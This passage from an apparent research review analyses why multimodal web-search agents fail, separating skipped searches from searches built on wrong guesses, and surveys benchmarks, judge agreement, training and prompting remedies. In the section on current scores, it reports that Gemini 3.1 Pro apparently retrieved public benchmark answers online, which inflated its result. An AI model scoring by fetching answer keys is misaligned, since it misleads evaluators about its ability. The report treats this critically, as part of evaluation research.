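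This test shows that the questions need the image, but it doesn't show that they need a tool. An agent that recognises a building on sight and never searches will also fail when the building disappears. To find out whether a question needs a tool, the evaluator should keep the image and remove the tools. Tao and colleagues did this, and none of their models could answer 239 of the 311 questions without searching. On the 204 questions set by Wu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *VisSearch-Bench*, no model scored above 6.37% without tools, while the best agent with search reached 26.47%. If an agent makes no calls on questions like these and answers wrongly, it has almost certainly under-called. (It might have failed anyway, since most agents with search did.)

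### How well do judges agree?

The rates for the six faults depend on a judge's opinion, so the researchers had other models judge 100 of the trajectories again. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance, given how often each judge applies the label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

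Judges from different model families agreed well on whether an answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.817. For the modality shortcut, kappa was 0.031, and the judges agreed on only 25% of the trajectories. Those figures imply a chance agreement of about 23%, which is possible only if one judge found the shortcut in more than 75% of the trajectories and the other found it in less than 25% of the same trajectories. Two judges from the same family had a higher kappa for the shortcut, but it was still only 0.260.

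The definition probably causes much of this disagreement, because it asks whether the agent used the image *sufficiently*. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest shortcut rate, often identified the image itself and answered without running a reverse image search. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether looking at the image was sufficient without the search.

To measure under-calling, an evaluator should therefore rely as far as possible on what the trajectory records, such as the agent's calls and queries. Deciding which calls were necessary still takes judgment, but the evaluator can do this once for each question, before reading any trajectories, by writing down what evidence would settle the answer.

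### What other error counts include

Tao and colleagues labelled each of Gemini-2.5-Pro's errors by hand with one main cause. The most common was "no relevant information found", at 51.1%, which they attribute mostly to queries that were noisy or too specific. Some of those queries may have named the wrong event, which would be drift, but a badly worded query about the right event would get the same label.

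The next most common was "hallucination", at 11.5%, in which the model settles on a wrong event from memory and then either doesn't search or dismisses contrary evidence in the pages it finds. Not searching is under-calling, but dismissing the evidence is a different problem because the agent already has what it needs. Tao and colleagues also have a separate category for failing to search, so their under-calling cases are split across at least two labels.

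Their check on another model, o3, isolates under-calling much better. They gave o3 ready-made image search results in one condition and let it choose its own tools in another. On 23 easy questions, o3 answered correctly with the ready-made results but incorrectly when it chose its own tools. The researchers read ten of those failed runs and found that in nine, o3 had never searched for the image and had relied on text searches or memory instead. Since image search results had led the same model to the right answer, the missing image search very likely caused those nine failures.

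Nine out of ten is not an estimate of how often o3 under-calls, though, because the researchers picked from questions that o3 had already answered correctly with image results. The overall scores also imply that 14 easy questions changed in the opposite direction, so some of the 23 changes were probably variation between runs.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers*, studied agents that can't take in sound or video directly, so they write programs to extract transcripts and still frames. They sorted the agents' OmniGAIA failures by main cause. "Knowledge retrieval and factual" errors were the largest group for all four agents, ranging from 27% for GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort to 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This category doesn't separate a missing search from a bad one. For GPT-5.4, another 20% of failures came from "insufficient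 exploration" of the supplied media. This resembles under-calling, but the missing calls are for a closer look at the recording rather than for a web search.

*TOBench* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) classifies failures on 100 customer-service and creative tasks. Its label "Missing Essential Tool" includes skipping a search for facts that change over time, which is clearly under-calling, but it also includes forgetting to save a file.

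Guo and colleagues distinguish "knowledge override" from "confirmation bias", the labels closest in name to the two failures. However, their judge saw only the submitted responses, which can't show whether the agent searched or what its query was.

| Source | Category | Relation to the two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Ineffective tool call | Covers both, plus good searches that found nothing |
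| *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* | Modality shortcut | Includes missing image calls, but judges disagree about it |
| *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* | Cross-modal contradiction | A possible result of drift |
| Tao and colleagues | No relevant information found | May include drift, along with badly worded queries |
| Tao and colleagues | Hallucination | Includes under-calling and dismissed evidence |
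| Chen and colleagues | Knowledge retrieval and factual | May include both |
| Chen and colleagues | Insufficient exploration | Under-calling of tools for examining the media |
| *TOBench* | Missing essential tool | Under-calling, plus forgotten final steps |
| *TOBench* | Tool planning error | May include drift, along with wasteful or repeated calls |

### Diagnosing one failed run

An evaluator can usually tell the two failures apart by asking four questions about the trajectory. Before asking them, the evaluator writes down the fact that decides the answer and checks which names appear in the question, the speech and any visible text. For the bridge question, that fact is which movable bridge stands near the Joliet Iron Works.

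1. **Did the agent make a call that could have returned the deciding fact?** If it made no calls at all, it under-called. If it made calls but none of them could have settled the matter, the next two questions show why.
2. **Did its first query contain a name that is absent from the media and the question?** If so, the agent supplied the name itself, and the name is a hypothesis. This isn't always a mistake, since Gemini-3-Pro also put its own guess, the Ruby Street Bridge, into its first query.
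3. **Did any query test a rival?** A query does this if its results could have favoured a different answer, even if it doesn't name one. An agent that built its queries on a wrong hypothesis and never ran such a test has drifted.
4. **Did the search return counter-evidence, and did the agent open and use it?** As Xiao and Yu's experiments showed, evidence can get lost at any of these stages, and a better query helps only with the first.

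The definitions overlap because an agent that drifts also fails to make the call it needed. To avoid counting a run twice, the evaluator can label it as drift if the agent's searches were based on a wrong hypothesis, and as under-calling if the agent simply didn't search for the deciding fact.

The two failed bridge runs are easy to classify this way, since the first question settles Qwen3-Omni's and the next two settle OmniAtlas's.

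In a harder example from Chen and colleagues, a video shows a surfing town in British Columbia, and the question asks how far boats must stay from killer whales just offshore. GPT-5.4 correctly identified the town as Tofino and searched for the official rules near there. It answered 400 metres, the limit it found for a protected corridor in the south of the province. The reference answer is 200 metres, because the corridor doesn't cover the waters off Tofino.

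This is a case of under-calling. After reading the search results, the agent wrongly assumed that the 400-metre rule applied, and it didn't search again to check where the rule applied. Its query was reasonable and contained no wrong guess, so this isn't tool-query drift. Because the agent had already searched once, a simple count of runs without tool calls would not include this failure.

### Mixed cases and other failures

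Some runs combine misperception with drift. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the agent has to identify a phone in a picture and then follow a chain of facts about its processor and titanium frame. The phone is an iPhone, and mistaking it for a Samsung misdirects every later step. Wu and colleagues describe a run in which the agent misidentified a map and then searched for the wrong place. An evaluator should record both the misperception and the drift in such runs.

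Other runs involve neither failure. In one *TOBench* task, Gemini 3 Pro had to work out a furniture budget from a sketch of a wedding layout. It opened the right image but counted 28 chairs instead of 27, an error no search could have corrected. In another run, described by Wu and colleagues, the agent noticed conflicting information and still reported the wrong entity, so its problem was how it used the evidence. Chen and colleagues attribute 21% of GPT-5.4's failures at low effort to problems with its tools or computing environment.

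Reading a trajectory shows what the agent did, but not always what would have saved it. A more reliable diagnosis would rerun the agent from just before the error, several times, with one thing changed:

| Change | What a correct answer would suggest |
|---|---|
| Require a search, but let the agent write the query | The missing call caused the failure |
| Replace the agent's query with a description of what the media show | The query caused the failure |
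| Give the agent a correct description of the image or sound | Misperception caused the failure |
| Give the agent the page with the counter-evidence | The agent could use the evidence but had not obtained or opened it |

None of these studies ran this full set of tests. The tests would be especially useful for runs like Qwen3-Omni's on the bridge question, where the model made no tool calls and had a wrong hypothesis. Requiring a search in that run might only have turned under-calling into drift.

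To estimate how common each failure is, an evaluator would need to diagnose a random sample of failed runs, and ideally some successful ones too. If an agent puts its own guesses into its queries just as often when it succeeds, that habit alone doesn't explain its failures. A sample of 100 failures would be enough for a rough estimate. If 30 of them were drift, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be roughly 21 to 39%.

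## Do better tools, more calls or stronger models remove the failures?

Better tools and stronger models both make multimodal agents more accurate, sometimes by a wide margin, while extra calls alone help much less. But an agent can still skip its most useful tool, and a strong model can still search for the wrong thing.

### Searching with the picture itself

A reverse image search takes a picture as its query and returns pages that show the same or similar images. In principle, this helps against drift because the agent doesn't have to name what it sees before searching.

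*Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* tested four models with and without this tool, keeping the other tools, the prompts and the settings the same. The last four columns show the percentage-point change in how often a judge found each fault when the tool was available. All the figures cover only runs that produced an answer.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Modality shortcut | Over-retrieval laundering | Phantom grounding | Cross-modal contradiction |
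|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.6 → 36.0 | −10.1 | −35.4 | +1.8 | +9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7 → 31.6 | −6.5 | −15.6 | +16.6 | +8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 8.6 → 22.5 | −23.2 | −1.9 | +18.9 | +13.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.5 → 61.3 | −0.3 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The first three models gained between 13.9 and 18.9 points. They less often bypassed the image or searched repeatedly only to answer from memory. But they cited more pages that didn't support their claims and more often accepted text that contradicted the picture.

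Some of that increase is to be expected, since an agent that finds few relevant pages has few to misuse. The trade was clearly worth making, because accuracy rose so much. It does mean that more of these models' answers came with a real page that failed to back them up. (The shortcut column is the least reliable, because judges disagreed so much about that label.)

Gemini 3.1 Pro gained only 4.8 points, which could easily be chance with about 120 answers. It often identified the image itself and skipped the reverse search. This saved one of its ten calls and lost little information when the identification was right, but it also meant that the model missed its errors more easily, because it had skipped the tool most likely to reveal them.

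This is under-calling in the best of the four models, and a better tool can't fix it if the agent doesn't use it. Yet the model ran out of calls in 76 of its 200 runs, more than any of the others, so it wasn't sparing with calls in general.

### Looking and listening through a tool

Reverse image search gave the agents something they lacked. Li and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which a tool replaces something the model can already do. In those runs, the model didn't receive the sound or pictures and had to query a tool about them. The tool was a second copy of the same model, so it was no worse at interpreting sound and pictures.

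| What the model received directly | Gemini-3-Flash score | Calls per task | Qwen3-Omni score | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and pictures | 51.7 | 4.4 | 13.3 | 0.2 |
| Pictures only | 50.0 | 7.6 | 15.8 | 0.8 |
| Sound only | 43.3 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 46.4 | 9.4 | 15.0 | 2.0 |

Gemini-3-Flash made up to twice as many calls and did worse every time. It solved only six fewer tasks without direct access to the sound, a difference that may be noise, but 30 fewer without the pictures.

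A likely reason is that the agent has to know what to ask. An agent that questions a tool about the video learns only what it asks about, so it may miss a street sign in the background that a model watching the video might notice. It could also put a wrong guess into the question. Asking "Which Chicago bridge is this?" would carry the mistake from the Joliet video into the perception step, before the agent had searched the web. Li and colleagues didn't check whether this happened.

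Qwen3-Omni gained slightly in two of the three arrangements. Li and colleagues conclude that perception tools help weak agents on easier tasks but hurt them on hard ones. The evidence for harm on hard tasks is thin, since the number the model got right fell only from seven of 78 to between three and six.

Adding a perception tool did help in *MERRIN* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on 162 questions that depend on images, video or audio on the web, without telling them which kind of material to look for. The search tools built into commercial models couldn't process video. Adding a tool that could process it raised the accuracy of four Gemini models by an average of 5.7 points.

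### When the agent keeps searching

Letting or pushing an agent to make more calls, an obvious remedy for under-calling, does not guarantee success. Li and colleagues plotted the number of calls in each OmniGAIA run and found that a substantial fraction of the longest runs, with more than 10 or 20 calls, still failed. They describe some of these agents as "thrashing", calling tools repeatedly without settling what they were unsure about. The plot can't show that long runs cause failure, because agents naturally make more calls on hard questions.

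On MERRIN, GPT-5.4-mini answered 14.0% of questions correctly without search and only 15.6% with its built-in search, even though it issued an average of 38.6 queries per question. When Wang and colleagues instead gave it tools for searching, opening pages and watching videos, it averaged 9.2 queries and answered 31.1% correctly. The better tools probably explain most of the improvement over built-in search.

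Too few searches didn't work either. Qwen3-4B averaged 1.7 queries with the fuller set of tools and scored 10.5%, against 10.3% without search.

Some of the more capable agents kept searching until they reached a time or search limit. Gemini Deep Research, a system built for long investigations, failed to finish within 15 minutes on 33.1% of questions. Two Gemini Pro models exceeded the limit on built-in searches and returned nothing for an average of 12.7% of questions. The smaller Flash and Lite versions did this for 3.1% and 0.4%.

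Wang and colleagues call this over-exploration, but Deep Research still had the highest score of any agent using built-in search, at 33.3%. If unfinished questions counted as wrong, it correctly answered about half of those it finished (33.3 / 66.9), although those may have been easier. An agent that times out also doesn't give the user a confident wrong answer.

Extra time helped people more than it helped agents. Five students answered 50 of the questions using ordinary web search. They got 59.2% right within five minutes and 71.4% without that limit. The best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the fuller tools, improved from 34.0% to 40.1%. The students averaged 2.9 searches per question and the agent averaged 9.1.

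Wang and colleagues also report that 38.1% of the sources the students used matched the reference sources, compared with 1.8% for the agent. This comparison is unfair to the agent because its figure appears to include every link in its results, while the students listed only the sources they consulted.

### What if the search were perfect?

To find out how much a better search could achieve, Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the right sources in three ways. The agent scored 40.1% when it had to find everything itself. It scored 43.4% when the right links were added to every page of search results, 45.5% when it had only the right links and no web search, and 47.7% when it had no tools but received the contents of those sources directly.

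Even when given the deciding evidence, the model got more than half the questions wrong. On this benchmark, eliminating both under-calling and drift would apparently fix only about one in eight of the agent's errors (7.6 / 59.9). The rest come from misreading or misusing the evidence. The fixable share may be somewhat higher, because the model couldn't replay part of a video in the last condition.

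In the middle conditions, the agent also under-called at a later stage. It didn't always open the right links when it had them, and sometimes relied on a title or snippet instead.

### Calls that don't change the answer

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* tested whether tools are the reason a model answers correctly after making several tool calls. It used two open models, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, which write short programs to crop, enlarge or measure parts of an image.

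The researchers compared each agent with the same model instructed not to write code, and with a separate model trained without any tool calls. They built the separate model from the same family of base models and trained it on DeepEyesV2's training material, after rewriting the worked solutions to remove the tool steps. All of them answered questions about photographs, text in images, charts and mathematical problems.

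Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one of the alternatives. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. In one example, one of the agents, DeepEyesV2 or Thyme, had to say what a glove in a street-food photo was made of. It wrote a program that loaded and redisplayed the original photo without cropping or enlarging it, and then answered. The model without tools answered correctly on its first try.

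These percentages slightly overstate the overlap, because a problem counted as solvable without tools if either of two models solved it. A more direct comparison looks only at questions on which the agent called a tool, and sets its answers against those of the same model without tools:

| Outcome | DeepEyesV2 (%) | Thyme (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right both with and without tools | 52.3 | 71.3 |
| Wrong both with and without tools | 29.0 | 20.3 |
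| Right only with tools | 9.3 | 4.5 |
| Right only without tools | 9.4 | 4.0 |

The tools broke about as many answers as they repaired. Some of the changes in both directions are probably just variation between runs.

The researchers then replaced each tool result in the agents' finished trajectories with an empty placeholder and asked for a final answer. DeepEyesV2's answers stayed right or stayed wrong on 83 to 94% of questions, depending on the type of task, which is a closer match than when the tools were forbidden. Making the call apparently influenced this model's answers more than reading the result did. For Thyme, the result mattered slightly more than the call.

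In these tasks the picture usually contains the answer and the tool only offers a closer look at it, so the results don't show that web search adds little. No amount of enlarging the Joliet video will reveal when the bridge was built. On MERRIN, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24.7% without search and 40.1% with the fuller tools. Still, for web search too, a tool call in a trajectory isn't evidence that the call mattered.

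### The same model, thinking harder

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that tools help when used well. They ran GPT-5.4 on OmniGAIA at four levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts or answers. They used the same model and harness (the software that runs the tools and passes the results back) at every level.

| Reasoning effort | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks |
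|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63.1 | 53.8 | 44.9 | 55.0 |
| Medium | 66.4 | 55.0 | 43.6 | 56.4 |
| High | 70.4 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 61.4 |
| Extra high | 82.0 | 75.0 | 64.1 | 75.0 |

GPT-5.4 got information about the sound and video only through programs it chose to run. It still beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, which processes both directly and scored 66.1 in the same study.

This seems to conflict with Gemini-3-Flash's losses when it had to look and listen through a tool. One possible explanation is that GPT-5.4 could make a full transcript and a set of frames and go back over them, while Gemini-3-Flash only got answers to its questions. The two models are also very different.

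The gains don't closely follow the number of calls. From low to medium effort, web searches rose from 5.7 to 8.0 per task and all tool calls from 25.5 to 31.8, but the agent solved only about five more tasks. From high to extra high effort, it solved 49 more. Chen and colleagues give OmniGAIA call counts only for low and medium effort, so the improvement from high to extra high could come from more calls, better-chosen calls or better reasoning about the results.

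A difference of a few points on OmniGAIA means little. When Chen and colleagues stopped GPT-5.4, set to high effort, from viewing images, its score rose from 61.4 to 64.4. This also suggests that an agent can solve many OmniGAIA tasks from transcripts and text extracted from the frames. On LVOmniBench, which tests understanding of long videos and needed no web search, accuracy across the four effort settings was 48, 53, 58 and 57%, so the highest effort brought no further gain.

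Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-5.4-mini on MERRIN. Raising reasoning from none to the highest setting added 3.1 points without search, 6.8 with built-in search and 8.6 with the fuller tools. Better recall or calculation should help about as much without tools, so the larger gains with tools suggest that some of the benefit comes from using the tools better, though with 162 questions the difference isn't certain.

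Neither study shows which failures the extra reasoning removed. Chen and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's errors only at low reasoning effort, and no one has counted under-calling and drift separately at each effort level. There is some reason to doubt that greater capability protects against drift. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, a wrong suggestion hurt GPT-5.6 Sol almost as much as the less capable Luna, but this was not true of Claude Opus 5.

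### Which part of the agent has to be strong?

A stronger model may be better at perception, planning or both. *Omni-Decision* assigns these jobs to separate models. A text-only planner chooses each call and decides when to answer, and a second model processes images and audio when the planner calls it. The system also keeps a running list of the evidence it still needs. The researchers swapped one model at a time and kept everything else the same.

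| Planner | Model that looks and listens | OmniGAIA score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 81.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-Omni | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Qwen3-Omni | 13.9 |

Even with much better vision and audio tools, Qwen3-Omni as the planner scored hardly more than the 13.3 it scored alone. Weak planners mostly either gave up or under-called, answering even though the system's list still showed what evidence was missing.

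Qwen3-Omni is an especially weak planner, so swapping it in exaggerates the contrast between planning and perception. With a mid-sized model from the later Qwen3.5 generation, replacing the planner lowered the score by 23.3 points and replacing the perception part lowered it by 15.8, a much smaller gap.

The 67 tasks that the best version failed look quite different. The researchers traced each failure by hand to the first mistake that the agent never repaired:

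- **Perception of the media:** 27 cases
- **Finding outside facts:** 22 cases
- **Checking evidence or resolving conflicts:** 9 cases
- **Computation:** 6 cases
- **Stopping too early:** 3 cases

A strong planner with a checklist nearly eliminated under-calling, if stopping early is a fair proxy for it. It's unclear whether drift was also nearly eliminated, because the 22 retrieval failures include both facts the agent looked up for the wrong person or thing and facts it didn't find, and the researchers don't count these separately.

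One failed task asked for the distance between a station named in a photo and a port mentioned in a recording. The agent couldn't read the station's name, and no search could have made up for that. It searched the web and ran calculations anyway, and after the system blocked its first attempt to finish, it estimated about 4.8 kilometres. Its answer did admit that the name was unreadable, whereas OmniAtlas made no such admission about its bridge.

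### How high are the scores now?

*Orchestra-o1* (2026) leads the OmniGAIA leaderboard that Li and colleagues run, with a score of 72.8. In this system, GPT-5 directs the work in at most ten rounds. Several papers have since reported higher scores, most recently *Qwen3.8-Omni* in September.

| System | Reported in | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with Gemini-3.1-Pro | *Omni-Decision*, July 2026 | 81.4 |
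| Gemini 3.1 Pro | *Omni-Decision*, July 2026 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | *Qwen3.8-Omni*, September 2026 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high effort | Chen and colleagues, May 2026 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | *Qwen3.8-Omni*, September 2026 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5 in *Orchestra-o1* | Leaderboard, April 2026 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chen and colleagues, May 2026 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Leaderboard, March 2026 | 57.2 |
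| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Chen and colleagues, May 2026 | 38.7 |

Progress has been fast. The best single model scored 62.5 in February, and within seven months a smaller "Flash" model scored 16 points higher. Qwen's models rose from 13.3 to 74.0. The table stops in September, so it omits the strongest models released since, which may well do better.

Two models have very different scores in different sources. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scores 57.2 on the leaderboard but 38.7 on the same questions in Chen and colleagues' study, a gap of about 67 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores differ by 13 points between two papers. The setup around a model can therefore matter as much as a new generation of the model, and a ranking that mixes setups may be wrong about which model is better.

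*Omni-Decision* reports that the same pair of models scored from 5.6 to 81.4 depending on the harness. That range probably overstates the harness's effect, because the rival harnesses may not have been working properly. One of the weak comparison systems, OmniAgent, scored 25.5 in this test but 66.4 when Chen and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.4. A fairer test in the paper kept the tools and models but replaced the evidence list with an ordinary growing history of results. The score fell from 81.4 to 60.3, which is still a large effect.

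Some agents may also have scored high by finding the answers online instead of working them out. OmniGAIA's questions and answers are public on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The *Omni-Decision* researchers blocked their own system from searching that site, but they couldn't block Gemini 3.1 Pro, which used its built-in search. They spot-checked Gemini's runs and found clear signs that it had retrieved material from the site. Its score of 79.4 is therefore a doubtful measure of how well it chooses its searches.

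## Which training and instructions reduce each failure?

Training can reduce under-calling fairly directly by teaching a model that rarely searches to search more often. Drift is harder to reduce because the agent has to look for something other than what it already believes. The largest measured improvement on drift came from adding one sentence to the prompt of text-only agents, but the same sentence made one of the models worse.

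### Training on runs that worked

Li and colleagues built OmniAtlas because open models were weak at both perception and tool use. They needed examples of good runs to train it, but they couldn't copy Gemini models' raw reasoning because the models don't expose it. Instead, Gemini-3-Flash described the images, sound and video in text, and DeepSeek-V3.2 used tools to solve the tasks from those descriptions. At each step, DeepSeek generated three possible continuations, and Gemini-3-Flash, which had the correct answer, removed the wrong and redundant ones. The researchers kept only successful runs and trained OmniAtlas on 2,156 of them.

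Qwen3-Omni then learned to predict the trajectories one token at a time, with the loss

L = −(1 / Σᵢ mᵢ) × Σᵢ mᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x)

Here yᵢ is the i-th token of the trajectory, and x is the question with its media. The number mᵢ is 1 if the agent wrote the token and 0 if a tool returned it. The model therefore learns when to call a tool and what to write in the call, but not to generate the search results.

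In the second stage, the newly trained model attempted the training tasks. When it failed, Gemini-3-Flash used the worked solution to find the first wrong step, and wrote a corrected version of the run up to that point. This gave pairs of openings, a corrected one (w) and the original wrong one (l). The researchers trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO):

L = −E[log σ(β log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − β log(π(l) / π₀(l)))]

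π is the probability that the model in training gives to an opening, π₀ is the probability that it gave before this stage, and β sets how strongly a change counts. At the start π and π₀ are equal, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls as the model makes the corrected opening more likely, relative to where it began, than the wrong one. Because each pair stops at the first mistake, the training corrects that mistake and ignores whatever went wrong later.

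| | Qwen3-Omni | After training on successful runs | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 13.3 | 18.9 | 20.8 |
| Ineffective tool call (%) | 81.1 | 65.3 | 59.4 |
| Reasoning error (%) | 79.7 | 68.1 | 64.4 |
| Visual perception error (%) | 31.7 | 32.2 | 30.3 |
| Audio perception error (%) | 33.9 | 35.8 | 31.9 |

Most of the gain came from the first stage. The second stage added seven correct answers out of 360, which could be luck. Perception barely improved, so the training did little to reduce wrong guesses that start with a misheard word or a misread sign. The model also solved seven of the 78 hard tasks, no more than before.

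### More calls or better queries?

The "ineffective tool call" label covers both missing and unsuccessful calls, so its decline doesn't show which improved. Counted in whole tasks, failures with this label fell by 78, but correct answers rose by only 27, because the judge attributed 51 more failures to other causes.

Li and colleagues also tested two related models of the same size as Qwen3-Omni, neither with OmniAtlas training. Qwen3-VL, which saw the pictures and used a tool for the sound, made 2.8 calls per task and scored 18.1. The text-only Qwen3, which used tools for both, made 2.3 calls and scored 17.2. Both scores were close to the 18.9 that Qwen3-Omni reached after the first stage of training, so calling tools more often could account for much of the gain. However, these are different models, and some of their calls went to image and audio tools.

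Unlike the base model, OmniAtlas could reopen parts of the video, audio or image, so its training may not explain all of the improvement.

This method may reduce under-calling more than drift. Every trajectory in the first stage shows an agent using tools, so the model trains on thousands of examples of calls. Few of them probably show an agent dropping a wrong guess, because the verifier cuts wrong branches as they appear. The second stage does start from the model's own mistakes, but Gemini-3-Flash has the answer when it corrects them. For the bridge question, the objective gives the same reward whether Gemini-3-Flash replaces "LaSalle Street Bridge" with "Ruby Street Bridge", which teaches a better guess, or with a search for bridges near the Iron Works, which teaches a way to test a guess.

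Two measurements would settle most of this. The first is the untrained Qwen3-Omni's score when it must search before answering. If that score were near 20.8, the extra calls would explain the gain. The second is how often each model's first query contains a name that appears in neither the question nor the media.

### Telling the agent to look for counter-evidence

Xiao and Yu tested two instructions aimed at wrong guesses, in a setting where a user names the wrong author of a fictional book and asks the agent to check. The first was to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis" before answering. The second was to read at least one source for "each candidate answer you have seen".

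The table shows the percentage-point change from each instruction in accuracy and in how often the agent opened counter-evidence. The baseline is the same wrong suggestion with no instruction.

| Model | Accuracy lost to the wrong suggestion | Search against the guess: opened | Search against the guess: accuracy | Read each side: opened | Read each side: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
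| GLM-5 | 21.2 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |

With the first instruction, Sol and Luna, the two models that had drifted most, retrieved the counter-evidence much more often. Sol regained nearly everything it had lost. This is good evidence that an instruction can reduce drift, at least in small text-only worlds with a keyword search.

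The second instruction helped these two models only about half as much, probably because of its wording. An agent that has searched only for the wrong author has seen one candidate, so it can satisfy the instruction by reading a source for that candidate.

GLM-5 improved for a different reason. It had already been opening the counter-evidence it found, so the instruction must have changed how it used that evidence. It also gained more than it had lost from the wrong suggestion. Even without any suggestion, GLM-5 had declined to name an author in about a fifth of its runs, and the instruction may have made it more likely to name one.

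MiniMax opened more counter-evidence but became less accurate. It was already poor at weighing the two sides, and the design of the test may have made this worse. Each world contains three documents for each author, so an agent that has settled on the right author will find plenty of evidence against that choice if it looks. To answer correctly, it has to prefer firsthand records to later ones, which the instruction doesn't mention.

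Xiao and Yu call these tests exploratory, and they tried only one wording of each instruction on six chosen models. They also tested the instructions only when the suggestion was wrong. An agent that searches for evidence against every guess will sometimes abandon a correct one, and these results don't show how often. Adding the sentence is easy and clearly worth trying in a system that uses a model like Sol, but it could do harm with a model like MiniMax, so developers should test it on their own model first.

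### Can a model learn the habit?

Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed two instructions from psychology for their number game. One of them, "Think-in-Opposites", tells the model to pick one property of its last three numbers and build a new set with the opposite property. After trying three even numbers, for example, it might try three odd ones.

"Dual-Goal" asks the model to find two rules, one describing the sets that fit the hidden rule (DAX) and one describing all other sets (MED). The feedback is "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no, so a set that breaks the hidden rule is an example of something the model is looking for rather than a failed attempt.

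For the six configurations with extended reasoning, the Think-in-Opposites instruction raised average success from 42% to 55%, and the Dual-Goal instruction raised it to 57%. Qwen3-32B improved from 41% to about 60% with either instruction, and with Dual-Goal its ratio of tests that broke its guess to tests that obeyed it rose from 0.14 to 0.77. For the five configurations without extended reasoning, Think-in-Opposites raised average success only from 19% to 25%, and Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%. A model apparently needs extended reasoning to use such an instruction.

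The researchers then trained models to follow Think-in-Opposites without being told to. They recorded what a model wrote when given the instruction, removed the instruction from the prompt, and trained the model to write the same thing. They included proposals from lost games among the 72,000 they used because they wanted to teach the model how to test a guess rather than how to name the rule. The trained models did about as well without the instruction as they had with it. The biggest gain came from training Qwen3-8B on the output of the larger Qwen3-32B, which nearly tripled the smaller model's success rate.

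The habit carried over to two other tasks, though less strongly. In a game where the model puts objects on a machine to work out which of them switch it on, the trained models beat the untrained ones, but an untrained model with the instruction in its prompt did better still. In competition mathematics with up to five retries, Qwen3-8B eventually solved 33% of the AIME 2025 problems before the training and 60% after it. Qwen3-32B rose from 73% to 80%, too small a change to count as evidence.

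In those retries, the researchers told the model each time it answered wrongly. A web search agent gets no such message, and that difference matters for drift. Jhaveri and colleagues didn't test tool use, which they name as future work.

### Keeping rival identifications open

An agent told to look for counter-evidence still favours one hypothesis. Struct-Searcher has the agent write down competing hypotheses and check them side by side, which Zhang and colleagues illustrate with the Eiffel Tower and the Tokyo Tower. It targets drift, especially drift that begins with an unclear image.

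The agent keeps a graph with four kinds of entry: the question, the goals it breaks the question into, hypotheses, and pieces of evidence. Links record which goals depend on others, and which evidence supports or refutes which hypothesis. "Find the construction date" requires "identify the building", so the agent must identify the building before it starts on the date. If the picture is ambiguous, the agent must list competing hypotheses and check them in parallel, with image and text searches where both apply. When evidence refutes a hypothesis, the agent stops all work on it.

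The rule for updating the set of accepted hypotheses K when evidence e arrives about hypothesis h is:

- **e supports h:** add h to K.
- **e refutes h:** remove h from K.
- **e does neither:** leave K unchanged.

Each hypothesis also has a confidence score, which rises with supporting evidence and falls with refuting evidence. The agent may answer when exactly one hypothesis remains and its score is high enough.

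The procedure that runs is less strict than the mathematics implies, because no separate program enforces the rules. The prompts describe them, and the model decides what counts as support and how much is enough. It could still record a list of *Blues Brothers* filming locations as support for the LaSalle Street Bridge. The score also counts evidence that a rival answer would predict too, so ten pages that match a wrong guess could outweigh one that tests it. The rule about order is probably more useful here, because an agent that followed it would have had to establish which bridge was in the video before looking up when the LaSalle Street Bridge was built.

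In a published example, the agent had to name the habitats of a bird in a photo, and the question mentioned that a German naturalist first documented the species in the late 18th century. The agent's plan already included the wing-barred seedeater as a candidate before the image tool identified the bird as a ruddy-breasted seedeater. The agent kept both as hypotheses and looked up who had described each. Linnaeus, a Swede, described the ruddy-breasted seedeater in 1766, and the German Johann Friedrich Gmelin described the wing-barred seedeater in 1789, so the agent rejected the tool's identification. This is a good example of text correcting a misread picture, although the agent was correcting its tool rather than its own first guess.

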